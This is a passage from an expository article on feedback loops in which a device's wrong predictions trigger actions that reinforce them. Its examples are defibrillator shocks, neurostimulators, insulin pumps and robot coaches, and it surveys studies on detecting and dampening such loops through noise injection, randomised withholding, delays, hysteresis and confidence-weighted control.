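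The causes ranked differently in Boersma's study, where the lead was outside the heart. Signals from outside the heart caused 40.5% of the 74 episodes with inappropriate shocks, the heart's own atrial signals caused 31.1%, and fast rhythms from above the ventricles caused 25.7%. The sensor's position therefore affects which errors enter the feedback loop.

Damaged leads account for few inappropriate shocks. In one analysis of 1,570 such shocks, described in the same 2019 review, noise and oversensing caused 8.5%, and problems with the lead or its connector caused 28% of that 8.5%, or about 2% of all the shocks. But leads wear out, and Crea, Cocuzza and colleagues (2025), in *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)*, give a cumulative failure rate of 0.6% after one year, 6.5% after five and 16.4% after ten. A damaged lead can also keep producing noise, and long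 runs of errors are the most dangerous kind in a feedback loop.

Inappropriate shocks tend to recur in the same people. In *Follow-up of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, 9.6% of patients had at least one, and half of those had more than one episode. One error may lead to the next, but patients with a lasting cause, such as permanent atrial fibrillation, would have repeated shocks anyway. In that study, 22% of patients with permanent atrial fibrillation received inappropriate shocks. The field data on speech recognition are ambiguous in the same way.

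### Whether the shocks themselves raise mortality

Van Rees and colleagues found that patients who had received one inappropriate shock died at 1.6 times the rate of those who had received none. After five shocks, the ratio was 3.7. If the shocks caused the additional deaths, false labels would do harm long after the shock itself. But atrial fibrillation often accompanies serious heart disease, so it could increase both inappropriate shocks and deaths.

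Suppose that 20% of patients have atrial fibrillation, which doubles their risk of death and raises their risk of an inappropriate shock from 7% to 21%. Patients who receive inappropriate shocks will then die about 1.2 times as often as the others, even if the shocks are harmless. With these invented numbers, atrial fibrillation explains only part of the Dutch result.

In *Survival After Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2021), Aktaş, Younis and colleagues combined five trials with 5,516 patients. Patients who had received only inappropriate shocks died at 1.23 times the rate of those without shocks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). After a first appropriate shock, and no inappropriate ones, the ratio was 2.31 or 2.78, depending on how the abstract's paired figures are read, so the dangerous rhythm that prompts an appropriate shock seems to matter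 more than the shock itself. The result for inappropriate shocks is compatible with any ratio from about 0.7 to 2.0, so it doesn't rule out the Dutch figure of 1.6.

A study published in 2013 matched 3,809 patients who had received a shock with 3,630 who had not, and compared death rates by the cause of the first shock. Patients shocked for atrial fibrillation or flutter died at 1.61 times the rate of those without a shock. The ratio was 0.97 after a shock for other fast rhythms from above the ventricles, and 0.91 after one for noise or oversensing. Crea and colleagues also report a worse prognosis after repeated shocks for atrial fibrillation, but not after shocks caused by lead failure.

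Shocks caused by noise are the most informative, because a lead can break regardless of how healthy the heart is. If shocks did lasting damage, mortality should rise after these too. The ratio of 0.91 is imprecise (plausible range about 0.5 to 1.7), but the range for the other fast rhythms is narrower (about 0.7 to 1.4). These results suggest that atrial fibrillation explains much of the association.

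However, the 2013 comparison included only people who had survived their first shock, so it excluded anyone who died at once because a shock had started fibrillation. The result is reassuring about the long-term effects of an inappropriate shock, but the comparison did not measure how often such a shock kills immediately.

### Brain stimulators that detect their own pulses

Some brain stimulators for epilepsy deliver pulses when they detect activity that may precede a seizure. Their rules are also largely set by hand. According to *Effects of central nervous system electrical stimulation on non-neuronal cells*, a doctor programs one of these devices, the RNS System, with the patterns that seem to predict each patient's seizures.

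Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *Advances in Neural Recording and Stimulation Integrated Circuits* (2021) how a device of this general type can trigger itself. A stimulation pulse changes the voltage of the surrounding tissue, and the change spreads to the recording electrode, where it is typically 10 to 100 times as large as the brain signals the device needs to detect. The detector can misclassify this change as a new burst of nerve activity and trigger another pulse, which again reaches the electrode.

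This loop needs no change in the patient's brain, because each pulse affects the signal directly. The chance that one pulse triggers another acts as the loop gain, and at 100% the pulses continue until something else stops them. Designers commonly prevent this by blanking, which means ignoring the sensor briefly after each pulse. Li and colleagues describe the mechanism from an engineering point of view but include no patient record of such a chain.

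### Heartbeats in a signal from the brain

Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease adjust their output to a brain rhythm that tends to follow the patient's symptoms. *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose stimulator responded to his heartbeat instead. His surgeons had placed the device on the left side of his chest, close to the heart, to keep it from interfering with his tennis forehand.

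During set-up, the patient's doctors chose a brain rhythm of about 12 cycles per second as the control signal. The recording showed regular peaks at 89 per minute, which looked like a pulse. The peaks shrank when he raised his arms, which moves the device away from the heart, and grew again when he lowered them. They also became smaller and slower when he held a deep breath. In one mode, the peaks repeatedly triggered stimulation. In another, which averages the signal for longer, stimulation strength fell slowly while his arms were up.

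The case shows that the signal affected the prediction and the prediction affected the action. It does not show a closed loop, because Sousa and Tinkhauser did not find that the stimulation altered his heartbeat. A slower loop could conceivably form if stimulation helped a patient move more, because the heart would work harder and its stronger or faster signal could lead to more stimulation. Nobody has reported this, and the doctors found the fault before it caused any known harm.

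Long-term records from the device might not have revealed the error. The brain rhythm and the heart's activity both fall at night and rise during the day and with exercise, so a graph of either could look like a plausible record of the patient's condition. Sousa and Tinkhauser add that some patients might even benefit from stimulation that follows the heart, in which case the improvement in their symptoms would also hide the error.

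### False glucose readings and insulin doses

In automated insulin delivery, a false reading can do harm without becoming true. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. The program acts on a number instead of a label, but the loop has the same four links. Since insulin lowers glucose, a reading that is too high causes the real level to fall too low.

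Suppose that the target and the true glucose level are both 6 millimoles per litre, but the sensor reads 3 too high. The program sets a dose to lower glucose by 2 units for every unit the reading is above the target. If it acted only on the first reading, it would set a dose to lower glucose by 6 units, to zero. With continued measurement, the reading falls along with the true level, and the program reduces the dose. The loop settles with the true level at 4 and the reading at 7.

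Feedback has therefore limited the error but can't remove it while the sensor is wrong. A more forceful program would do more harm. If it were set to lower glucose by 10 units for every unit of excess, the reading would settle at about 6.3, close to the target, while the true level fell to about 3.3, low enough to need treatment. Strong negative feedback corrects disturbances in the body, such as a meal, but it also shifts the true level by nearly the full amount of the sensor's error.

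Timing adds another problem because injected insulin keeps working for hours, and a pump that delivers only insulin can stop the flow but can't take back a dose or raise glucose. If the sensor recovers after an hour, the program will detect the falling level and stop delivery, perhaps too late. The person may then eat sugar, overshoot the target and prompt the pump to deliver more insulin, which could start an oscillation. A false low reading, for instance when someone sleeps on the sensor, makes the pump hold back insulin. Glucose then rises, but the program can correct this once the pressure is gone. The numbers here are invented, and this account is based on how such pumps work, not on patients' records.

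### Events missing from device records

The defibrillator recordings prove that the full loop can occur in a patient, but not how often it does. Doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case than an inappropriate shock that did nothing. The cohort figures count inappropriate shocks but don't show how many of them started a new dangerous rhythm. Regoli and colleagues found no death close in time to a shock, but their study included only seven inappropriate interventions. Even if one in ten such interventions were fatal, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no deaths among seven.

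Near misses are easy to overlook. Doctors did not find the earlier false detections, which the device had cancelled, until Fontoura's patient came to hospital because of the shocks. If the noise had stopped sooner, he might have had no reason to come. Needless brain stimulation could be even harder to notice because it may cause no symptoms.

The cause of an event can remain unclear even after someone examines it. Thuraiaiyah and colleagues could not establish the cause of 5 of the 13 inappropriate shocks in Danish children. In Regoli's study, 29 of the 215 events with symptoms remained unclassified.

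Devices generally save a detailed recording when their classifier detects an episode, so a state that the classifier misses may also be missing from the log. One of the Danish children died after a defibrillator had correctly ended an episode of ventricular fibrillation with a single shock. The fibrillation soon returned, but its signal was too weak for the device to detect, so the device did not deliver a second shock.

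## Detecting the loop in a running system

Doctors could trace the defibrillator cases because the devices stored the heart's signal before and after each shock. A device that reads stress or fatigue usually has no such record of the user's true state. Its maker will probably monitor its accuracy instead, but accuracy can improve in a feedback loop while the device does harm.

### Accuracy that improves as people get worse

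Suppose the robot coach predicts which of 1,000 users will be tense in ten minutes and flags 100 of them. If it does nothing, 60 of the flagged users become tense and 40 stay calm. The table compares this with two hypothetical actions. An interruption upsets 30 of the 40 users who would have stayed calm, while a soothing message calms 50 of the 60 who would have become tense.

| | No action | Interruption | Soothing message |
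|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later tense | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Flagged, later calm | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Not flagged, later tense | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, later calm | 860 | 860 | 860 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 95% | 87% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Total who become tense | 100 | 130 | 50 |

AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen tense user above a randomly chosen calm one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The interrupting coach has the highest AUC scores but leaves the most people tense, while the soothing coach has the lowest scores because it prevents the tension it predicts.

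Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if a group of patients then does worse than before. In their example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but now gives it only to patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts short survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help. Those patients die sooner than they did under the old policy, which raises the model's AUC.

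A rise in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on who received the action before the device was introduced. Suppose the device acts on people at high risk of something undesirable. If nobody received the action before, a rise means harm and a fall means benefit. If everyone did, the meanings are reversed. The rule assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of people stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested it on simulated data, not hospital records, so they did not estimate how common such harm is. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar danger in hospitals, where a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

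Calibration is a better clue. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that 60% of the people given a 60% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes, and so is useless for decisions. In the table, the flagged users' risk moves from 60% to 90% or 10%. A maker who saw such a shift would know that something had changed, but the cause could be a hotter gym or a new group of users rather than the classifier's actions.

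Retraining can hide the harm further. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that was trained on intensive-care data and then retrained on records its own predictions had influenced. When clinicians always adopted the predicted label, the false-alarm rate rose with every update. Anyone who checked the model against those labels would have counted the false alarms as correct. Adam and colleagues proposed discarding records whose labels were probably wrong, which requires a way to identify those records.

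Even a separate assessment of someone's mental state may not be independent of the system. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, points out that a clinician may already have seen the system's label, and that a person may describe their feelings differently after weeks of hearing the system's interpretation. Kim suggests comparing people under three conditions: the system makes a prediction and keeps it hidden, shows it without acting, or acts on it. This would separate the effect of the label from that of the action. The essay reports no experiment.

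### Adding random noise to a prediction

A more direct test is to change the prediction slightly and see whether the next one changes too. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). They were concerned, for example, that if a classifier labeled a search result as news, the search engine would feature it, more people would click on it, and the clicks would make it look even more like news.

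Let ŷ(t) be the classifier's prediction at time t. The system adds a small random number ν(t) and acts on the sum. The maker then estimates how strongly the next prediction depends on the noise:

β̂ = Cov(ŷ(t+1), ν(t)) / Var(ν(t))

This is the slope of a straight line fitted to the next prediction against the noise. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. A random number generator produced the noise, so a steep hill or a bad night's sleep can be related to it only by chance. If the next prediction tends to be higher after positive noise, the noise must have affected it through the system's action. The slope measures the combined effect of all four links, so the maker doesn't need to know how the feedback travels.

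The precision of the estimate depends on the amount of noise and the number of predictions:

standard error ≈ s / (σ√n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of predictions, and s is the residual deviation, which is the spread in the next prediction that remains after allowing for the current one. Suppose σ is 0.1, s is 1 and the true slope is 0.3. With 10,000 predictions, the standard error is 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1, so the estimate would typically be three standard errors from zero. Halving σ would mean 40,000 predictions were needed for the same standard error. If the coach makes one prediction a minute, 10,000 predictions take about 167 hours, or 50 minutes from each of 200 users.

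The method assumes that feedback adds an amount to the next prediction that depends only on the prediction the system acted on. The formula for the standard error also assumes that the predictions are independent. Successive readings from one cyclist are not independent, so the coach's maker would need a calculation that allows for this.

A slope of 0.3 also understates the loop gain if the effect of an action lasts. In the stress model, 60% of any extra stress carries over to the next step, so the next prediction shows only 40% of the effect of a lasting error. A slope of 0.3 would then mean a loop gain of 0.75. The average slope can also hide differences between people. If one user in ten has a slope of 1.2 and the others have 0.2, the average is 0.3, but an error would grow in the first group.

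Small noise also rarely changes what a device with a threshold does. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, noise of 0.1 changes only about 190 of 10,000 actions. The test then measures the action's effect almost entirely on borderline users. Wager and colleagues also developed a version that fits a curve instead of a straight line and allows for a jump at the threshold. It can't determine the curve's overall height, so it would miss feedback that raised everyone's readings by the same amount, whatever the device predicted.

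The pilot study used about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, half to train a classifier and half to simulate five time periods, with noise of 0.1. The feedback came from a handful of artificial rules that raised certain features at random after a high prediction. These rules broke the assumption that feedback adds to the next prediction, but the method still recovered the approximate shape of the feedback. It also fitted the feedback accurately in six further simulations, including one with no feedback. The pilot shows that the calculation works on realistic data, but it did not test how people respond when a system adds noise to actions that affect them.

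### Withholding actions at random

Adding noise to search rankings may lose someone a click, but random changes to an insulin dose could injure a patient. Wager and colleagues recommend choosing the noise according to the harm it does. If the largest change matters most, for example, the system can add or subtract the same small amount each time. A user of the robot coach could reasonably agree to an occasional unnecessary pause if the maker explained the test and let them leave it. But a patient who has lost consciousness can't agree to a random change in when a defibrillator delivers a shock.

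Randomly withholding the action is often easier to justify, because nobody receives an action the device would not have taken anyway. Suppose the interrupting coach leaves a random half of its 100 flagged users uninterrupted. About 45 of the 50 it interrupts become tense, compared with about 30 of the 50 it leaves alone. This difference reveals harm that was not visible in the accuracy figures. But if the action does help, as a fatigue alarm may help a driver, withholding it leaves some people worse off.

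Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculated how many people such comparisons need. Their own method assigns predictions by coin toss before anyone trains a model, then tests whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group, and s is their sum, the estimated minimum number per group is

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2(p₁ − p₀)²)

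For the coach's 60% and 90%, this gives 16 people per group. If the interruption raised the share only from 60% to 63%, each group would need about 2,000. At these sizes, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many people.

Some effects are too small to detect with any acceptable number of people. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases regions of indistinguishability, and in their simulations even 10,000 people per group were not always enough. They also assume that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If an interruption calmed half of the users and upset the other half equally, the test would find no difference. In a device in use, their coin tosses would also make the coach interrupt people for no reason. Withholding the action only from flagged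 users avoids this, and the same formula applies.

The users left alone also provide a fair test of the classifier, because its action could not have changed their state. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains why ordinary hospital records often can't replace such a group. If a hospital offers extra help to every patient with a risk score above 10, it has no untreated high-risk patients to compare with the treated ones. Pausing the help for everyone would solve this, but it could leave a trained team without work. A randomised trial avoids the pause, but testing the model only on the untreated group wastes half or more of the data. The paper therefore also uses the treated patients, weighting them so that as a group they resemble patients who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. In tests on synthetic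 and real data, this method picked the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

If randomising is impossible, a maker can compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who should be very similar apart from the device's action. With the coach's threshold of 4, for example, the maker could compare what happens after readings of 3.9 and 4.1. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models and thresholds that change during the study. The paper was motivated by a fall-prevention clinic, to which emergency departments refer older adults using a changing risk model. The comparison applies only near the threshold, so the maker would learn little about a cyclist whose reading is 5.42.

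In any of these designs, the maker has to choose what to compare. The coach's next label shows whether an error can return, but not whether the person has changed. An independent measure, such as a rating by an observer who does not know what the coach did, can show whether the person became tense or only the signal changed.

### Errors that change a robot's behaviour

Many wrong predictions do no harm. For instance, a car may wrongly predict that a distant vehicle will change lanes when this doesn't affect how the car should drive. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) presents a method that uses regret to find the errors that matter. Regret compares the action a robot took with the best one it could have taken if it had known what the people around it were about to do.

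The usual measure subtracts the rewards of the two actions, where the reward is the score that the robot's planner tries to maximise. Nakamura and colleagues instead use probabilities:

regret = max P(a | what people did) − P(â | what people did)

Here â is the action the robot took, and the maximum is over all the actions a it could have taken. P is the probability that the planner would assign to each action with hindsight. The result lies between 0 and 1, which makes different situations easier to compare. In one simulation, a car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move, changed lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved too sharply to avoid nearby traffic. The difference in reward was almost the same for the crash (11.4) and the swerve (11.7), but the new measure gave 0.56 and 0.34 respectively.

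Among 96 simulated driving scenes, the 20 with the highest regret had only a 35% overlap with the 20 in which the predicted paths were least accurate. A test with a real wheeled robot and a pedestrian gave a similar result. Regret was 0.078 when the robot predicted the pedestrian's path correctly, 0.053 when it was wrong but could still reach its goal safely, and 0.307 when a wrong prediction led to a collision.

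Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the driving model on 20 high-regret scenes. On unseen high-regret scenes, the collision cost fell from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after training on 20 random scenes. Training on all 76 available scenes reduced it to 1.2. The evidence that regret identifies useful training data is promising but thin, because the test used only three high-regret scenes.

The measure is poorly suited to detecting self-fulfilling errors because it keeps people's observed behaviour fixed and changes only the robot's action. If the coach interrupts a calm cyclist who then becomes tense, the calculation includes that tension for every alternative action. Stopping the exercise may then look like the best action, with a regret near zero. Detecting the error would also require a model of how the cyclist would have behaved without the interruption.

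### Detecting mistakes from people's reactions

A second classifier could detect people's reactions to a robot's mistakes. It might use the user's face to identify the coach's false label before the next skin reading. Its measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it.

In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) used recordings of 26 people talking with a robot that failed three times in a row. They trained a separate model for each person on features such as facial movements, posture and voice. The best model distinguished video frames before any error from frames after an error with 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74% when they trained it only on neutral frames and reactions to the first error, then tested it on reactions to later errors. Errors repeat in a feedback loop, so the lower figure is more relevant.

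Even the 93.5% is probably higher than a robot in use would achieve. The researchers randomly divided the frames into training and test sets, so almost identical frames from the same second could end up in both. They also counted every frame after the first error as an error frame. A model could therefore do well by recognising that someone had shifted in their chair as the session went on.

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse performance in 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one in 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges. The best detector had an AUC of 0.48 on people who were not in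 its training data, which is no better than guessing.

The same general method reached an AUC of 0.78 on short internet clips of obvious confusion, so the difficulty seems to lie in the conversations. To check this, Janssens and colleagues showed 20 silent clips from the conversations to 17 human raters. The raters were right 56% of the time and did not agree with each other. Always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time.

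Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a mistake without showing it. The button may have made this more likely, because it gave people another way to report the mistake. The raters also could not hear the conversation. The conclusion is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all robot errors outside the laboratory drew some reaction. That reaction could be a smile, which a detector must distinguish from the smiles people give when nothing is wrong.

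*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest in which teams had to detect reactions in people their models had never seen. One task used webcam videos of 45 people watching robots and humans fail. The other used videos of 29 people watching scenes that stopped before the outcome, and teams had to judge from each person's face whether they expected things to go badly. The organisers' models barely beat chance. In the first task, their model recognised most failures but very few of the videos without one, partly because 87% of the videos showed failures. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' model in at least one task. People working with a robot may react differently from these participants, who were watching a screen.

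| Task | Included people the model had not seen? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, any error | No | 93.5% accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, from first to later errors | No | 74% accuracy |
| Janssens and colleagues, mistakes in conversation | Yes | AUC 0.48 |
| Parreira and colleagues, watching failures | Yes | F1 0.50 (organisers' model) |
| Parreira and colleagues, expecting failures | Yes | AUC 0.56 (organisers' model) |

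The F1 score in the table is an average over failures and non-failures, so a model can't get a high score just by always choosing the more common label.

### When the detector joins the loop

A detector that changes the robot's behaviour is another classifier inside the loop. Stiber, Taylor and Huang tested one live in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025). Twenty-eight people worked with a robot arm, first to build a small bench and then to pack boxes. For half of them, the robot monitored facial movements and remarks for possible reactions to an error. If it detected one while the arm was moving or shortly afterwards, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The other half had to report errors themselves.

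The robot with the detector caught every error that people noticed, although people reported 61.5% of the errors in the building task themselves. It took an average of 9.0 seconds in the building task and 4.8 seconds in the packing task, compared with 11.2 and 6.7 seconds for the other robot. The detector worked better on people it hadn't been trained on than the results from recordings would suggest, but the system also used information about when the robot was moving and could ask the user about a possible error. When the facial detector caught an error first, the detection time was recorded when it first flagged the error, before the user confirmed it.

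People working with the detector were also quicker to report errors themselves. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged them to speak up. Part of the difference may instead come from the detector catching some errors before slower users could report them, which would leave faster reports even if nobody had changed their behaviour. But participants said in interviews that the questions made the robot seem more like a teammate, so the detector had at least changed how they saw it.

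If the robot asks whether something is wrong after a false alarm, the question could annoy the user, and their expression could trigger another question. The design limits this by making the facial detector temporarily less sensitive whenever the user answers that nothing is wrong. This is negative feedback, but it relies on honest answers. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had made a mistake. If such a person says that all is well after a real error, the robot becomes less likely to detect the next one.

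A maker can test this second loop in the same way as the first, by suppressing a random share of the questions and checking whether the detector then raises fewer alarms. The maker also needs independent checks on the detector. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers automated judges that accept or reject the output of clinical AI systems. It recommends that clinicians review samples of both accepted and rejected output, because the judge's criteria may miss a harm. A fixed set of reference cases can reveal that the judge has changed, but clinicians also need to review new cases to check whether it still works for current patients. For the robot arm, the equivalent would be to review moments when the detector raised no alarm.

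### Medical devices outside their intended operation

Another approach is to learn how a device and its user normally behave together and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. For the coach, a reading that stays high after the exercise stops could be a sign of lock-in, although the user may also have been stressed from the start.

*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) applied this idea to automated insulin delivery. These systems usually rely on the user to announce each meal so that the pump can deliver extra insulin. If the user forgets, glucose rises and the program has to respond without information about the cause. The device is then operating in a way its designers did not intend, even though the classifier and the sensor are working correctly.

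Ngabonziza and colleagues used data from five people with type 1 diabetes who had eaten snacks without taking the usual extra insulin. They converted the relationship between glucose and insulin over time into greyscale images and trained a neural network for each person to distinguish the period around a snack from a later period without food. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

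These results come from very few meals. One person's 310 snack images, for example, came from only 11 snacks, so many of them must have been closely related. Each snack period ran until two hours after eating, by which time much of the rise in glucose may already have happened. The test used recordings, so the alarms never affected a pump or a patient.

With this accuracy, most alarms in daily use would be false. Suppose a detector is right 65% of the time, whether or not there was an unannounced meal, and such meals occur in 5% of the periods it checks. Then only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. A pump that gave extra insulin after every alarm would mostly give it to people who had not eaten.

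## Design changes that reduce the instability

A pump that gave insulin after every weak alarm would do less harm if it waited for more evidence of a meal. Waiting is one of several ways to weaken a feedback loop. Halving the gain of any one link halves the gain of the whole loop. But a device's help depends on the same links that carry its errors, so each remedy also makes the device less helpful.

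### Waiting before acting

Waiting before acting weakens the link from prediction to action, because a false label that disappears during the wait never affects the user. The best evidence comes from MADIT-RIT, a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 people with new implanted defibrillators to one of three settings. The participants had weakened hearts but no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms. The table's figures come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012). "Therapy" means pacing or a shock.

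| | Conventional | High rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Therapy at 170–199 beats per minute | After 2.5 seconds | None | After 60 seconds |
| Therapy at 200 or more | After 1 second | After 2.5 seconds | After 12 seconds (2.5 from 250 beats) |
| Inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shocks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
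| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Deaths | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Nearly all the improvement was in pacing. The share of patients who received inappropriate pacing fell from 17% to 2% and 3%, while the differences in inappropriate shocks were not statistically significant. Appropriate therapy also became less common without an increase in fainting, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular tachycardias end on their own. A device that paces immediately would record each of these as a successful treatment.

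The percentages correspond to about 34, 16 and 21 deaths. Patients in the high-rate group died at 0.45 times the rate of the conventional group (plausible range 0.24 to 0.85). The ratio for the delayed group was 0.56, but its range of 0.30 to 1.02 just includes 1, which would mean no effect. One possible reason for the lower death rates is that needless pacing does harm, as it did to Mondal's patient, whose device paced him into a second tachycardia. The American College of Cardiology treats the result as a hypothesis for further study. The trial counted therapies and deaths but not whether one false detection led to another, so it is evidence that acting less is safe but does not measure the feedback loop. The high-rate setting also changed both the threshold and the delay, so that group's results can't be attributed to waiting alone.

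Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, changed how much evidence the device needed. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that requiring 30 fast intervals out of 40, instead of 18 out of 24, reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. At 200 beats per minute, this raises the minimum wait from 5.4 to 9 seconds.

The drawback is that some people who need treatment get it late or not at all. In *AHA*, a news report on the MADIT-RIT trial, Stuart quotes an editorial by Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to wait for certainty. He accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important arrhythmias, because he expected better survival overall. The defibrillator maker Boston Scientific funded the trial.

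A prosthetic leg can't wait seconds to change modes, but a delay of 90 milliseconds reduced classification errors from 1.30% to 0.42% in an offline analysis. The analysis covered three people with above-knee amputations who used a powered knee and ankle. The figures count all errors, not just the critical ones that disturb balance, and an offline analysis can't show how the wearer would have responded to the errors that remained.

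The delay also keeps the leg in the old mode 90 milliseconds longer when the wearer really does change activity. The volunteer in the 2012 experiment did not feel unstable after errors of 100 milliseconds, but he was walking steadily on a treadmill. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, studied real transitions by switching the knee's mode by hand at various times while five able-bodied people and two amputees changed tasks. Research on moving between level ground and slopes has identified four to five phases of the step in which a leg can switch modes without disturbing the wearer's balance. A short delay may therefore be harmless if the switch still falls within one of these phases.

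### Repeated readings and hysteresis

Another way to wait is to require two positive readings in a row. If a classifier gives a false alarm in 5% of readings and its errors are independent, two consecutive false alarms occur in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. But if pedalling caused the first false alarm, the user is probably still pedalling at the next reading. If that makes the second reading 60% likely to be wrong too, the rate is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%.

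The rule helps even less after the device has acted. If the robot coach has already irritated someone and each reading now has a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold, requiring two in a row reduces the chance of another interruption to 36% at best. The rule would cut false alarms twentyfold in a calm user with independent errors, but by less than half in a user the device has already disturbed. In the stress model, where two consecutive false alarms cause lock-in, a device that ignored the first alarm in every run would lock in after three consecutive false alarms. The rule also misses more real cases, because a classifier that detects tension in 90% of readings would detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

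Hysteresis uses a higher threshold for entering a state than for leaving it. With a single threshold of 4, readings of 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 and 4.2 would change the coach's label three times. If the coach applied the label "stressed" above 4.5 and removed it only below 3.5, the same readings would leave the label unchanged.

But the gap between the thresholds must be wider than the change the device itself causes. The calm cyclist's reading swings from 5.42 while pedalling to 3.38 at rest, so it crosses both thresholds and the coach still keeps stopping and resuming the exercise. Raising the upper threshold to 5.5 would end this oscillation, but the coach would then miss most people who were tense while sitting still, whose readings averaged 4.44.

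Setting a lower threshold for leaving a state than for entering it can also prolong lock-in. With a single threshold of 4, an irritated user whose reading falls to 3.8 loses the false label, but if the threshold for leaving is 3.5, the label stays. If that threshold were 3.3, even a calm user's resting average of 3.38 would be too high to remove the label.

### Help that grows with confidence

A device can also act at once but less strongly when it is unsure. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, tested this on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The user steers the arm with a keyboard, while the robot tries to work out the user's goal from a list and help them reach it. The arm's movement is a mixture:

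movement = α × user's command + (1 − α) × robot's command

Here α is the user's share of control. The robot sets it from its confidence, c, in the most likely goal:

c = tk / (2(λ + excess cost)) and α = min(1, 1/c)

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can move, and λ is a constant that keeps the confidence from becoming too large. The excess cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal. If the path fits the goal well, the excess cost is small and the confidence is high. At c = 4 the user keeps 25% of the control, and at c = 1 or below the user has all of it.

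Many earlier systems instead compared the goals on their list with each other. Suppose the user's movements would have a probability of one in 10,000 if they wanted the first goal and one in a million if they wanted the second. Neither goal explains the movements, but the comparison gives the first a probability of 99%. When Zurek and colleagues steered the arm towards a goal that was not on the list, this kind of probability quickly rose to nearly 100% for a wrong goal. A robot relying on it would have taken all control from the user. The confidence measure stayed low for every goal, so the user would have kept full control.

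They then compared the method with a standard one in a study where non-experts used the arm to reach a known goal, reach an unknown goal, and do an unknown pouring task. They measured distance from the intended path, smoothness, and effort compared with steering unaided. The new method did significantly better on the unknown tasks and about as well on the known one. It also learned the new tasks from demonstrations, so it could help with them later. The drawback is slower help at the start, because the robot takes over only as evidence builds up.

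With this method, a wrong guess about the user's goal can still reinforce itself. The robot calculates its confidence from the arm's path, which its own help changes. If it begins to help with the wrong goal, the path may fit that goal better, the confidence may rise, and the robot may take more control. Giving the user full control at the start makes this less likely. A designer could also base the confidence on the user's commands alone.

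A classifier of bodily states also needs a confidence measure that reflects whether the situation resembles its training data. The ankle exoskeleton used such a measure when it switched off because its seven neural networks disagreed. A measure based on distance from the threshold would give the coach high confidence in the false label for the calm cyclist, whose reading of 5.42 is far above the threshold of 4.

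### Limits on authority

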